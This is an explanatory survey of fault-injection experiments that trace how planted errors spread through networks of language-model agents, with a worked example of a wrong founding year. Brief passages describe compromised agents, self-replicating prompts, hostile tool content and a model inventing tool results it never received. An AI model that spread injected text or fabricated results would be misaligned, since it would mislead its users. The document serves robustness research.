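# Fault-injection methods for tracing how errors spread through networks of AI agents

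## What a fault-injection experiment on AI agents consists of

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately putting a known error into it and recording what happens. Engineers have used it on computer hardware since the 1970s and later applied it to software. Since about 2025, researchers have also used it on networks of AI agents. The error they inject is usually false or damaged text, and they mainly record which agents take it up and pass it on.

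A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. A plain chatbot only answers questions, while an agent can also plan several steps, call tools such as a web search or a database, keep notes, and act on what comes back. An agent network is several agents that pass messages, files or results to one another. The software that runs the network takes text that one agent has produced and inserts it into the text that the next agent reads. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list requests, observations, tool results and pieces of evidence as the content passed this way. The communication graph shows which agents' output enters which agents' input, and its shape is called the topology.

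Take a small network that writes company reports. A planner breaks the client's request into questions, a researcher looks them up, a writer turns the researcher's notes into a draft, and a checker approves or corrects the draft. The company in question started in 1978. The researcher's source has two digits swapped and gives the year as 1987. (Real systems look much like this. One of the test systems that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, used is a book-writing network with a researcher, a planner, a chapter researcher, a drafter and a quality-control lead.)

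Agents coordinate almost entirely in free text, so their failures tend to spread without any exception or crash, as Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAS-FIRE*. An ordinary database can also hold a wrong year, but when an ordinary program produces garbled output, the next program may reject it because a field is missing or a checksum doesn't match, and the run stops. If the researcher agent writes "the company opened in 1987" and the year is wrong, the sentence is still well formed, so no format check stops it from reaching the next agent.

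Zhou and colleagues measured how often failures were silent, meaning that the run continued after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop, then failed anyway. When they blocked the final handoff of evidence, none of the resulting failures was silent. When they delivered the message with required content missing, 76.2% were silent, compared with 26.3% when they altered the message's meaning. Wrong messages therefore don't always go unnoticed, but some agent or rule has to check their content because the delivery system won't.

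### Where the method comes from

In the earliest hardware experiments, engineers shorted connections on a circuit board and watched what happened. By 1997 the tools were much more refined. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes one called FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that placed a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber under a radiation source. Heavy ions struck one processor and flipped bits inside it. The other processor served as a reference, and a mismatch between the two revealed the damage. Experiments on AI agents also need a reference for comparison, but one is harder to find.

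Software tools removed the need for radiation by overwriting memory or dropping messages between machines. The practice then moved to large internet services. At Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) gave the discipline its name and a standard design. Engineers split a small share of users into two groups and make a service, such as the one that stores bookmarks, fail for only one group. They then compare how many video streams start per second in each.

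That count is measured at the outer boundary of the system. Netflix engineers also watched internal readings, but they framed their hypotheses around the boundary because they cared whether people could find something and watch it. That is sensible for a streaming service, but tracing an error from one agent to the next requires looking inside the system.

### Why plant an error instead of waiting for one

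Agent networks fail often. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that Cemri and colleagues annotated some 1,600 runs from seven popular frameworks and found failure rates between 41 and 87 percent. But the same failure rarely occurs at the same place often enough to give useful counts. Waiting for a hundred runs in which the researcher's source happens to swap the same two digits, for example, is impractical. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about communication faults, many of which are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

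Even when a natural failure occurs, people disagree about where it began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three screened experts review 289 runs and mark every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. This doesn't look like carelessness, because the experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expects a web search first, while another accepts code.

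Definitions can settle some of these disputes, though only by convention. Suppose the year 1987 got into the company report by accident and spoiled it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, hold that if a later agent has the job of catching such mistakes and misses one, the failure belongs to that agent. So the checker is at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different rule: find the steps whose correction would have rescued the run, and blame the earliest. Now the researcher is at fault. Both rules are defensible, and they give different culprits for the same log. (Even with their definition in hand, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a first-round agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.)

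Software does no better at tracing the origin. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of its automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. In and colleagues reply that such scores come from an answer key that allows only one cause per failure. That is a fair complaint, but it can't fully explain the low scores. Nobody disputes the answers in the 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues, who planted the faults themselves, mostly operational ones such as a slow tool or a misdirected request. They removed the labels from 250 faulty runs and asked models which of ten types of fault each run contained. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time.

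An experimenter who plants an error has a record of where and when it began. But as Hsueh and colleagues noted in 1997, injection shows how a system handles emulated faults and doesn't estimate how long the system runs between natural ones. Planting a wrong year in a source can establish how often the report goes wrong when a source is bad, but not how often sources are bad. Zhou and colleagues report that 80.2% of the faults they applied ended in a failed task. That figure is also conditional on a fault being present, so it isn't an estimate of the failure rate of any system in use.

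### The parts of an experiment

The experiment starts with a fault, which is an error that the experimenter plants. In this example, the fault is the year 1987 in place of 1978. The experimenter needs to know the fault's exact content because the agents may reword it. The writer's finished text, for instance, may reflect the false year only in the phrase "nearly forty years in business". It also helps to choose an error that the agents would seldom make unprompted, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell which copies came from the planted one.

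The injection point is where the fault enters. In the example, the false year enters through a tool result, the document that the researcher's search returns. It could instead enter through the client's request, the researcher's message to the writer, or an agent's standing instructions. Typically, a small piece of software intercepts text on the connection and replaces it; *AgentCheck* (2026) describes one that works between an agent and its tools. The first agent to receive the fault, here the researcher, is the seed agent.

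Dose is how much fault the experimenter injects. The year could be wrong by nine or by ninety, in one document or in five, for one agent or for all of them, once or at every lookup. Hardware engineers could also vary the dose in these ways. Messaline, a French tool that Hsueh and colleagues describe, could set how long a fault lasted and how often it recurred, and could inject faults at up to 32 points at once. For agent networks, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the same false information to every agent that reads a shared input with giving it to only one agent.

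The experimenter then has to fix the communication graph, because the same fault at the same dose can spread differently in a different graph. In the company report example, work passes along a simple chain from planner to researcher to writer to checker. If the experimenter adds a link from the company register straight to the checker, the checker can compare the draft with the register and is more likely to catch the error.

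The matched clean run, which uses the same task and configuration without the fault, is the counterpart of the reference processor. Zhou and colleagues send their clean runs through the same injection software, which hands each message on unchanged, so the software itself can't account for a difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues serve every agent from one local model and set it to pick its most probable next word each time, which removes most of the randomness, but some variation between runs remains. When they delayed a reply between two agents by about 15 seconds, the measured difference between the faulty run and its clean partner ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, because the receiving agent's own work took a varying amount of time. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, and Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times. Yu and colleagues warn that the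 clean run is free of the planted error but not necessarily correct.

Next comes the test of adoption, and before it a humbler check. Exposure means that the planted error has demonstrably reached an agent's input. This sometimes fails to happen. Of 16,200 faulty runs that Zhou and colleagues scheduled in their main experiment, 318 never reached the point of injection, and they left these out of the analysis. Adoption means that an agent treats the error as true or acts on it. If the researcher notes that "one source gives 1987, which conflicts with the register", the false year is sitting right there in its output and the researcher hasn't adopted it. (So a search for the string "1987" won't do as a test.)

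The last part of the experiment is the measure of spread. A hop is one transmission, so source to researcher is hop 1, researcher to writer is hop 2, and writer to checker is hop 3. Coverage is the share of all agents that hold the error at a given time. If the checker approves the false year, coverage is three agents out of four, because the planner did its work before the source came in. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of agents that one affected agent affects directly. In a chain it can't exceed one, however readily the agents accept errors, because each has only one successor. This suggests that such numbers depend heavily on the structure of the graph.

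### Four fates of a wrong year

Suppose the client asks in 2026 whether the company has been in business for at least 30 years. The correct answer is yes, because the company is 48 years old. An evaluator checks only whether the report's answer is right.

The researcher may reject the error immediately, having found 1978 in the company register. Or the researcher and the writer may both adopt 1987 before the checker corrects it. Or nobody may catch it, and the report gives the wrong year but still answers the client's question correctly, because a company founded in 1987 would be 39 years old, which is more than thirty. If the client had asked about forty years instead of thirty, the same uncaught error would have changed the answer from yes to no.

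| Fate of the error | Researcher's notes | Writer's draft | Final report | Client's question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 | At least 30 years? | Yes | Right |
| Corrected later | 1987 | 1987 | 1978 | At least 30 years? | Yes | Right |
| Passed on harmlessly | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 | At least 30 years? | Yes | Right |
| Decisive | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 | At least 40 years? | No | Wrong |

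Three of these runs get full marks, so someone who sees only the scores would call them equally robust. One has a careful researcher, and another depends entirely on its checker. The third has no working defence. It handled the year exactly as the failed run did, but was lucky with its client.

A wrong score is ambiguous too. The writer might have botched the subtraction, and would have done so with the correct year as well. This is where the clean run earns its keep. Zhou and colleagues count only those faulty runs whose clean partner succeeded, and ask what share of them failed:

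$$L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{faulty runs that fail although the clean partner succeeds}}{\text{all faulty runs whose clean partner succeeds}}$$

This removes tasks that the network couldn't do even without the injected error. It still can't distinguish between the three ways an injected error can end in a right answer, so the experimenter has to read the intermediate messages to tell them apart.

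The problem also occurs in real experiments. Zhou and colleagues recorded 1,457 runs in which the fault visibly changed something downstream but the task still succeeded, about a tenth of the runs with such a change. The score alone would not distinguish these from runs in which the fault had no effect. They also describe a run on a Reddit task in which a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, the verifying agent accepted it, and the final answer matched the expected one word for word. The run counted as a failure only because their evaluator required the evidence as well as the answer.

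### Accidents, compromised agents and self-replicating prompts

The swapped digits are an accidental fault. Nobody is trying to spread the year 1987, so it spreads only when agents pass the date along in the course of the task. If the client never asks about the company's age and the writer leaves the date out, the error stays in the researcher's notes. Once the checker has restored 1978, no earlier agent tries to change it back.

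A compromised agent is one whose instructions or outputs an adversary controls. In an experiment, the experimenter plays the adversary. A compromised researcher could repeat 1987 after the correction, invent a second source for it, or add a new falsehood to every message. Because the agent keeps introducing errors, the dose grows with the length of the run. Jia and colleagues test a related fault by altering an agent's standing instructions so that it accepts whatever a named colleague sends without checking it. The altered agent isn't hostile, but a hostile colleague could spread errors through it with little further effort.

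A self-replicating prompt is text that leads an agent to pass the same text, or its substance, on to other agents. It may carry a false claim or a harmful instruction. Unlike the founding year, which spreads because a company report needs one, self-replicating text can spread even when the task doesn't require it. The categories can overlap, since a compromised agent may send out such text. An uncompromised agent may also read it on an ordinary web page.

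The distinction matters for measurement. The experimenter controls the source of an accidental fault, and later copies are by-products of ordinary work. But every agent that takes up self-replicating text becomes a new source, so the amount planted at the start may be little help in estimating how much is circulating ten messages later. Researchers who study such text have therefore borrowed terms from epidemiology, such as "infected agents" and "infection rate". The infection rate can mean the share of agents, of contacts or of runs in which the text took hold, so the same experiment can give three very different percentages.

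## Kinds of fault and where they are inserted

The wrong founding year could enter the company report through the client's request, the register search, a message between agents or the researcher agent itself. The error is the same in each case, but where it enters determines which agents had a fair chance to catch it, and therefore which agent the resulting faulty report counts against.

### Faults that raise an error and faults that stay plausible

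Many of the faults that researchers inject contain no false statement at all. A search times out, a tool is missing or a server refuses permission, and the researcher gets an error message where the year should have been. This is a good test of whether an agent retries, looks elsewhere or admits that it failed. But the experimenter has planted no false content, so there is none to follow from agent to agent. (The researcher may well invent a year to fill the gap. That year could differ from run to run, though, and nobody would know in advance what to look for.)

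If the search works normally but returns the wrong year, 1987, the researcher agent gets no error message. It and every agent after it must judge whether the content is true. Only this kind of fault tests how false content spreads.

*AgentCheck*, a July 2026 system that alters a tool's response on its way to an agent, has 120 test scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Four types are visible failures: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed data fields. Another four return bad data without an error code. The data may be out of date, contradictory, off-topic or empty. The last four put hostile content into the tool's response or description. Five agent configurations passed an average of 92% of the scenarios with visible failures and 47.5% of those with bad data. The best configuration, which ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, passed 29 of the 40 bad-data scenarios.

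An ordinary repair shows why. On the weakest configuration, which used Llama 3.3, a wrapper that repeats failed calls raised the passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to all 10. On out-of-date data the count went from 4 to 3. The wrapper reacts to error messages, and out-of-date data doesn't come with one. (It also cured refused permissions, from 3 of 10 to 10, probably because the injector alters only one call and the repeated call gets the real response. In practice a server that has refused once tends to refuse again.)

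Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found a similar split. Their software detects a failed tool call and adds a note about what to do next. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. They measured no gain on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 tasks with both silent corruption and visible failures. That is too few tasks to settle much, but the result is what one would expect, since the software has to detect a failure before it can help.

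### The shared task input

The injector intercepts the client's request before the first agent reads it and rewrites one premise. For example, if the client requested a report on the company, the injector changes this to a report on "the company, founded in 1987". Everything else must stay the same. In particular, the register must still give the correct year, 1978, or no agent could discover the mistake.

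When the fault is in the client's request, a wrong report counts against the network as a whole, because no agent started from a correct request. It's also debatable whether the agents did anything wrong. Clients usually know when their own companies opened, and an agent that repeats a client's date is doing what the client asked. So the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether the right response is to correct the date, ask about it or accept it.

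Altering the task input can make spread harder to measure. If the software shows the client's request to all four agents, all four may end up with 1987 although none of them passed it on, and coverage would still be complete. An experimenter can trace how the error spreads between agents by showing the altered request only to the planner.

### The tool result

The injector can instead change one value in the response to the researcher's search, leaving the client's request, the search terms and every other tool response unchanged. If the researcher's notes contain 1987 but contained 1978 in the clean runs, the altered response is the likely cause.

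*AgentCheck* comes close to making the fault the only difference between two runs. The agent first does the task with its real tools while the software records every response. In the faulty run, the software replays those responses but changes exactly one. If the fault leads the agent to make a call that wasn't recorded, that call goes to the live tool, and from then on the runs can differ for reasons other than the fault.

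*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector for the same connection. It works on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, and can make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent. Its developers matched the mix of faults to 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects, so the experiment reflects problems that occur in practice. But people can only report faults they notice, so the mix may underrepresent plausible wrong values, which are easy to miss.

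The altered response may also contain a clue to the fault. One *AgentCheck* scenario asks for the current population of India, and the injector replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion but leaves the census date in the response. Two configurations still gave a recent figure, while the other three presented the census figure as current. A swapped founding year comes with no such date, so the researcher can catch it only by checking another source. Noticing a date and checking a second source are different skills, so an average over both kinds of scenario is a poor measure of either.

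A tool can also return a false success report. Suppose the checker spots the error and calls an editing tool to restore 1978. The injector blocks the edit but returns a message that the file is saved. The checker now has false information about the state of the work rather than about the company. If the report goes out with 1987 in it, the checker is at fault for not reopening the file.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia) also reports the share of runs in which a fault "propagated", which ranges from 46% to 58% across the five configurations. A language model judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, assigned this label when an agent treated faulty or malicious data as correct. Mazumder and Lia warn that the judge may apply the label too often, so they treat the rates as upper bounds.

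The paper's figures suggest that the excess is large. For the DeepSeek configuration, the judge gave the label to 66 of 120 runs (55%), including two of the 40 security runs (5%). Even if it also labeled all 40 bad-data runs, the other 24 labels went to the 40 runs with a visible failure. Yet by the system's fixed pass/fail rules, the same configuration handled 39 of those 40 runs correctly. This comparison assumes that the judge and the rules scored the same 120 scenarios. On a sample of 96 runs, the judge had agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement did not prevent the excess labels here.

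The label "propagated" is also misleading here. *AgentCheck* tests one agent at a time, so the label at best measures whether that agent adopted the error, since there is no second agent for it to spread to.

### The message in transit

The injector introduces a message fault after the sender finishes writing and before the receiver starts reading. Zhou and colleagues place their interceptor at this point, without modifying the agents' reasoning, tools or model calls. They then compare the original message with the delivered one to confirm that the change arrived.

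In the example, the researcher writes 1978 but the writer receives 1987, so the researcher bears no blame. The writer becomes the seed agent, and a wrong report counts against the writer and the checker.

The researcher's own notes, however, still have the right year. If the writer can ask "are you sure about the date?", the researcher will answer 1978 and expose the fault. If the researcher had made the mistake itself, it might just repeat 1987. In a network where agents talk back and forth, altered messages may therefore make errors look easier to correct than they are. In a one-way chain this difference disappears, because agents can't question the ones before them.

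*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, an instrument that covers messages, tool calls and model calls. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. Each operation, such as sending a message, becomes an entry in a trace. The experimenter can direct a fault at one agent, one phase of the work or one connection. The affected operation keeps its usual type and place in the trace and gains a label that names the fault, so a faulty run is easy to compare with a clean one. Sending and receiving have separate entries, each with a digital fingerprint of the message.

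That record is useful for tracing errors, but nearly all of the instrument's 14 built-in faults are delays, lost messages, errors and malformed output. The instrument can cut a message short, and what remains may look complete. None of the 14 faults replaces a correct value with a plausible wrong one, though users can add their own.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the instrument with one-second delays. They measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the length of the delay, on 30 programming tasks with five runs of each. In a two-agent demonstration, delaying the message between the agents gave a mean amplification of 1.3. In ChatDev, a larger network that imitates a software company, the mean was 59.2, or almost a minute of extra running time for a one-second delay.

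The median amplification from delaying a message in ChatDev was only 6.6, so a few very long runs produced most of the average. Delaying a model call instead gave a mean of 48.1 and a median of 13.9. The message delay therefore slowed runs more by the mean but less by the median. Seyedghorban and colleagues also point out that the same task can unfold differently from one run to the next. If a faulty run took 30 seconds longer because of this variation alone, dividing by a one-second delay would still give an amplification of 30. The figures also measure only time, and a delayed message can still be accurate.

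### The agent itself

An experimenter can make an agent faulty by changing its standing instructions before the run, leaving the model, tools and connections as they were. If the instructions tell the researcher agent to give the founding year as 1987, it becomes a steady source of the error. This shouldn't count as adoption, since the experimenter ordered it. The run tests only the agents downstream. The experimenter still has to check that the researcher agent sent 1987, because a model may not follow the instruction or may hedge the date.

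The other way to insert a fault is to rewrite what the agent produces. AgentChaos, a tool from 2026, does this at the connection between the agent and its model, which usually runs on a remote server. It intercepts the model's reply and alters it before passing it to the agent, without changing the agent's code. Of the tool's 65 configurations, 48 combine a type of fault (server error, timeout, empty reply, truncated reply, garbled characters or wrong format) with a target (the reply's text or its tool calls) and a timing (once, on every call, on the first three calls or on 30% of calls). The other 17 are special cases.

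Only a few of those special cases, such as an outdated value in a tool call, resemble the wrong year. Truncation is a borderline case, because a shortened reply can look complete. AgentChaos reports that truncation did the most damage of all the fault types and that diagnosis methods identified it only 4.3% of the time. However, it removes content and doesn't insert a claim that one could trace.

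Altering the model's reply differs from altering a message because it puts 1987 in the agent's own history, as something the agent wrote itself. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers that suggests how much this matters. Those researchers moved a wrong claim around in a model's input without changing a byte of it. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claim was moved from the model's own earlier thoughts to a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. The tasks were mathematics and logic, so the size of the effect in a network of agents is unknown, but it would be rash to treat a rewritten reply and a rewritten message as the same fault.

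Several agents often share one model, so a fault inserted into every reply from that model affects all of them. Such a run has no seed agent, so researchers can't tell whether an error spread between agents or was injected into each one.

### The same wrong year at each point

| Injection point | What the injector does | Where 1978 survives | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task input | Puts 1987 into the client's request | Register | Whether any agent checks the client's premise |
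| Tool result, wrong value | Makes the register search return 1987 | Other sources, if there are any | Whether the researcher checks a second source |
| Tool result, false success | Blocks the correction to 1978 but reports it as saved | Register and checker's notes | Whether the checker reopens the file |
| Message | Changes 1978 to 1987 between researcher and writer | Register and researcher's notes | Whether the writer or the checker catches a colleague's error |
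| Agent's output | Changes 1978 to 1987 in the researcher's own reply | Register | Whether the researcher corrects itself, then whether the others correct it |
| Agent's instructions | Orders the researcher to give 1987 | Register | Whether the others resist a source that never gives way |

The third column matters as much as the last. Suppose the final report gives 1987 in nine of ten runs after the altered search, but in only three of ten after the altered message. The likelier explanation is that the checker consulted the register, which gave 1987 in the first set of runs and 1978 in the second. The difference probably doesn't mean that the writer relies more on search results, because it read the same sentence in both cases.

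### MAS-FIRE: fifteen faults in three networks

MAS-FIRE, which Jia and colleagues published in February 2026, combines several of these injection points. It injects 15 types of fault through three routes. Eight types imitate errors within an agent, and seven concern relations between agents or between agents and the user.

| Route | What it changes | Fault types |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | An agent's standing instructions | Conflicting roles; blind trust in another agent |
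| Prompt modification | The user's request | Contradictory requirements; vague requirements |
| Response rewriting | An agent's output or stored history | Unworkable plan; loss of critical information; memory loss; overfull context; hallucination; wrong tool; wrong parameter value; malformed parameter |
| Message routing | Who receives a message, and how often | Message sent back to its sender; message repeated many times; message sent to unrelated agents |

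Few of the 15 fault types plant false content. The clearest example is hallucination, in which the injector replaces a verified fact with a plausible false one or deletes a word such as "likely". Tool faults alter the call the agent sends, not the answer it receives. Routing faults don't change the text of messages. Response rewriting also happens at the boundary, after the agent has produced its output. The receiver can't distinguish a planted hallucination from a real one, but the false claim may never have been part of the sender's reasoning.

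A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the faults that required an understanding of the text. This keeps them fluent and relevant to the task, but their severity varies because a hallucination may alter either the fact on which the answer depends or a detail that nobody uses.

Jia and colleagues ran three networks, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3:

- MetaGPT writes code by passing work along a fixed line of roles, with a shared pool of messages that all agents can read. It solved 99.0% of 164 programming tasks with GPT-5 and 89.0% with DeepSeek-V3 when there was no fault.
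- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A judge agent checks each answer and sends bad ones back for another attempt. On 400 questions it scored 87.0% and 78.3%.
- Camel pairs an agent in the role of a user with one in the role of an assistant. It managed 37.8% and 33.0% of 251 simulated shopping tasks.

The main measure is the robustness score, the share of originally solved tasks that the network still solves under a given fault. It is the counterpart of the failure share that Zhou and colleagues calculate from matched clean runs.

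Each task ran only once per condition. A network may solve a task by luck without a fault, then fail it in the run with a fault for unrelated reasons, and the score still counts that failure as fault damage. The problem is worst for Camel, which solves barely a third of its tasks even without faults.

Three further measures describe what happens during a run. The occurrence rate is the share of faulty runs in which the network reacts to the fault. The local success rate is the share of those runs in which it repairs the fault, and the success rate is the share in which it also completes the task. If the network reacts to the wrong year in 40 of 100 runs, restores 1978 in 30 and delivers a good report in 25, the rates are 40%, 75% and 62.5%.

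Four of the researchers read logs and catalogued the reactions, and GPT-5 then labelled the remaining runs. On a held-out sample its agreement with the human labels was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Jia and colleagues sort the reactions into four tiers by the source of the protection:

- **Mechanism:** the structure of the network, such as automatic retries or a loop that returns bad work.
- **Rule:** fixed code, such as a filter that discards duplicate messages.
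- **Prompt:** the wording of the instructions, which may keep an agent in its role.
- **Reasoning:** the model itself notices that something doesn't fit.

In the company report, the checker's power to send back a draft belongs to the first tier, and a writer noticing that an annual report is from 1982 belongs to the last tier.

The lower tiers handle faults with a recognisable form well. For tool faults, the mechanisms reacted in at least 85% of runs and repaired every fault they reacted to. MetaGPT's rules caught all the routing faults, and its robustness score stayed above 93%. The occurrence rate is harder to interpret at the higher tiers. For hallucinations, it is 100% at the reasoning tier in every network, but this is unlikely to mean that the agents detected the false statement each time, because MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 still completed only 23.3% of its tasks under that fault.

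In MetaGPT, the stronger model, GPT-5, kept 45.3% of tasks when hallucinations were injected, almost twice DeepSeek-V3's share. With unworkable plans, GPT-5 kept 55.9% and DeepSeek-V3 kept 43.8%. But in Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 did better under blind trust, a fault in which the injector told the judge agent to accept the answers it was supposed to check, and then put errors into the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek-V3 kept 70.6% of tasks under this fault, while GPT-5 kept 6.3%.

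Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to obedience, because GPT-5's judge followed the corrupted instruction while DeepSeek-V3's judge often checked the answers anyway. They report that GPT-5's judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of the failed cases. That figure is exactly 100 minus the score of 6.32, so it appears to be the overall failure rate rather than a separate count. Their explanation is still plausible, but the fault combines an altered instruction with false content, and measuring the instruction's contribution would require testing each part alone. The result also doesn't show that weaker models are generally safer, since MetaGPT's score under blind trust fell to zero.

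Jia and colleagues' other main conclusion is that networks with a feedback loop neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear networks to collapse. The evidence seems to be differences in score between systems. With unworkable plans, for example, Table-Critic stayed above 89% while MetaGPT fell as low as 43.8%. But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing code, so the systems differed in task as well as structure. The loop also failed when the fault was in the judge's own instructions, with GPT-5 scoring 6.3%. Linear networks can also have other protection. When critical information went missing, MetaGPT's agents could recover it from the shared pool and kept more than 90% of their tasks, against about 67% for Camel.

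AgentChaos offers a fairer comparison in one respect, because it gave four networks the same programming tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the share of tasks solved by 48.6 percentage points in MapCoder, a pipeline, and by 18.5 to 24.2 points in three networks that debate or revise their work. The ranking of the networks varies by model, although AgentChaos states that it is identical for all four models tested. In the paper's table, EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other models. MapCoder loses the most with every model, which supports the case against pipelines. However, the four networks also differ in their prompts and roles, and most of the faults were missing or damaged replies, not false statements.

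## Establishing that an agent received and adopted the error

Even if the company report is wrong more often when the register search returns 1987, the agents may not have adopted the planted year. The researcher agent may never have run the search, or the writer may have failed for reasons unrelated to the year. The checker may have detected a conflict and rejected every draft, which counts as a failed task even though the checker didn't adopt the error. The experimenter has to rule out these explanations one at a time, starting by checking whether the error reached the agents at all.

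### Checking exposure

Suppose the injector is set to alter the reply to the register search, but the researcher's model learned about the company in training and writes 1978 without searching. The injector never acts and the report is correct, so anyone who counts correct reports will credit the researcher with resisting an error it never received.

To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues check each delivered message against the original, or check the delivery log if the fault withholds or delays the message. If a run ends before reaching the message they meant to alter, they mark the fault as not applied. This is how they identified the 318 runs they set apart.

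The check matters more when the fault is injected further from the agent. In 3,600 other runs, Zhou and colleagues disrupted the network connection beneath the agents, for example by dropping or corrupting packets. They recorded no symptom at the receiving agent in 36.0% of these runs. Corrupted packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because ordinary network software discards and resends them. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%, so a log that contains only "delay injected" doesn't show which one the agent encountered.

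*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a case in which the agent was rarely exposed to the injected error. In the study's first analysis, from April 2026, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to reject 95% of the injected errors. Gurram's revised analysis found that the model had run no tool in 165 of 175 faulty runs, so the injector rarely had anything to corrupt. The model wrote its tool request and its final answer together, and the software around it accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could act. Many of these answers reported results that no tool had returned. The model was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the fault. It appeared robust because it was inventing data instead of using the tool output that the fault would have corrupted.

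Leaving out unexposed runs is right if the question is what agents do with an error once they have it, but researchers should report the number left out alongside the result. Zhou and colleagues left out 2% of the scheduled runs, too few to change much. If one network missed the injection point in 2% of its runs and another in 40%, the second network's remaining runs might be an unusual selection, such as the tasks on which it worked most carefully.

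### Comparing with a clean run

Once the error has arrived, the experimenter needs to know what would have happened without it. Zhou and colleagues' measure $L_{\text{clean}}$, the clean-conditional loss, is the share of failures among faulty runs whose clean partner succeeded. Suppose a network attempts 100 tasks and solves 80 of them in clean runs. With the fault, 35 of those 80 fail:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \frac{35}{80} \approx 44\%$$

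Not all 35 failures can be attributed to the fault, because results can change between runs without one. In Gurram's study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini got different right-or-wrong labels on about 15% of tasks, even with sampling randomness turned off. Suppose that 10% of the clean successes in the example fail when the experimenter repeats the clean run. Then about 8 of the 80 tasks would have failed without the fault, and the fault accounts for roughly 27 of the 35 failures, or 34% of the 80 tasks.

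The experimenter can learn that 10% only by repeating the clean runs. A single clean success may be luck, and by selecting tasks with a clean success, the measure also selects the lucky ones. When the experimenter runs these tasks again, with or without a fault, the success rate can only stay at 100% or fall. (The same applies when experimenters inject faults only into tasks that an agent has already solved once, which is a common way to save money.)

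Zhou and colleagues report how much the rates vary between their three repetitions. They calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs, because three attempts at the same task are not independent. The margins can be wide. With 80 tasks, a loss of 44% has a 95% interval of about 33% to 55% from sampling alone.

### A wrong argument in the first tool call

Clean-conditional loss excludes tasks that fail in the clean run but succeed in the faulty one. Gurram's study includes these tasks, which proved informative.

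The agents in this experiment answered questions with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In each run, the injector intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument (a value the agent passes to the tool) with a wrong but valid-looking one: Manchester for London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days away. The tool then answered the altered request. The agent couldn't refuse the wrong argument, because the injector inserted it after the agent had written the call. However, the agent could notice that the result didn't fit and ask again.

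Gurram paired each faulty run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

| | Right with the fault | Wrong with the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean run | 230 | 286 | 516 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 47 | 522 | 569 |

The clean-conditional loss is 286 out of 516, or 55.4%. Gurram's main result is instead the rise in the error rate, from 52.4% without the fault to 74.5% with it, a difference of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). This rise is much smaller than the loss partly because more than half of the tasks failed in the clean run, so the fault could not cause new failures among them.

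A wrong city is unlikely to help an agent, so the 47 pairs that went from wrong to right probably did so mostly by chance. Chance presumably also explains some of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong. The difference in error rates subtracts the 47 from the 286, while the loss counts only the 286.

Exposure matters here too, because in 351 pairs no tool ran in either run, and Gurram's scoring marks all of these as wrong on both sides. In the 376 pairs where the faulty run made at least one call and every call passed the tool's format check, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This is probably closer to the effect of a wrong argument once a tool has acted on it. However, which pairs fall in this group depends on how the agent behaved in the faulty run, so Gurram treats the figure as a description and not as a clean estimate of cause and effect. The models are also old,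 including GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the effect sizes may not carry over to current agents.

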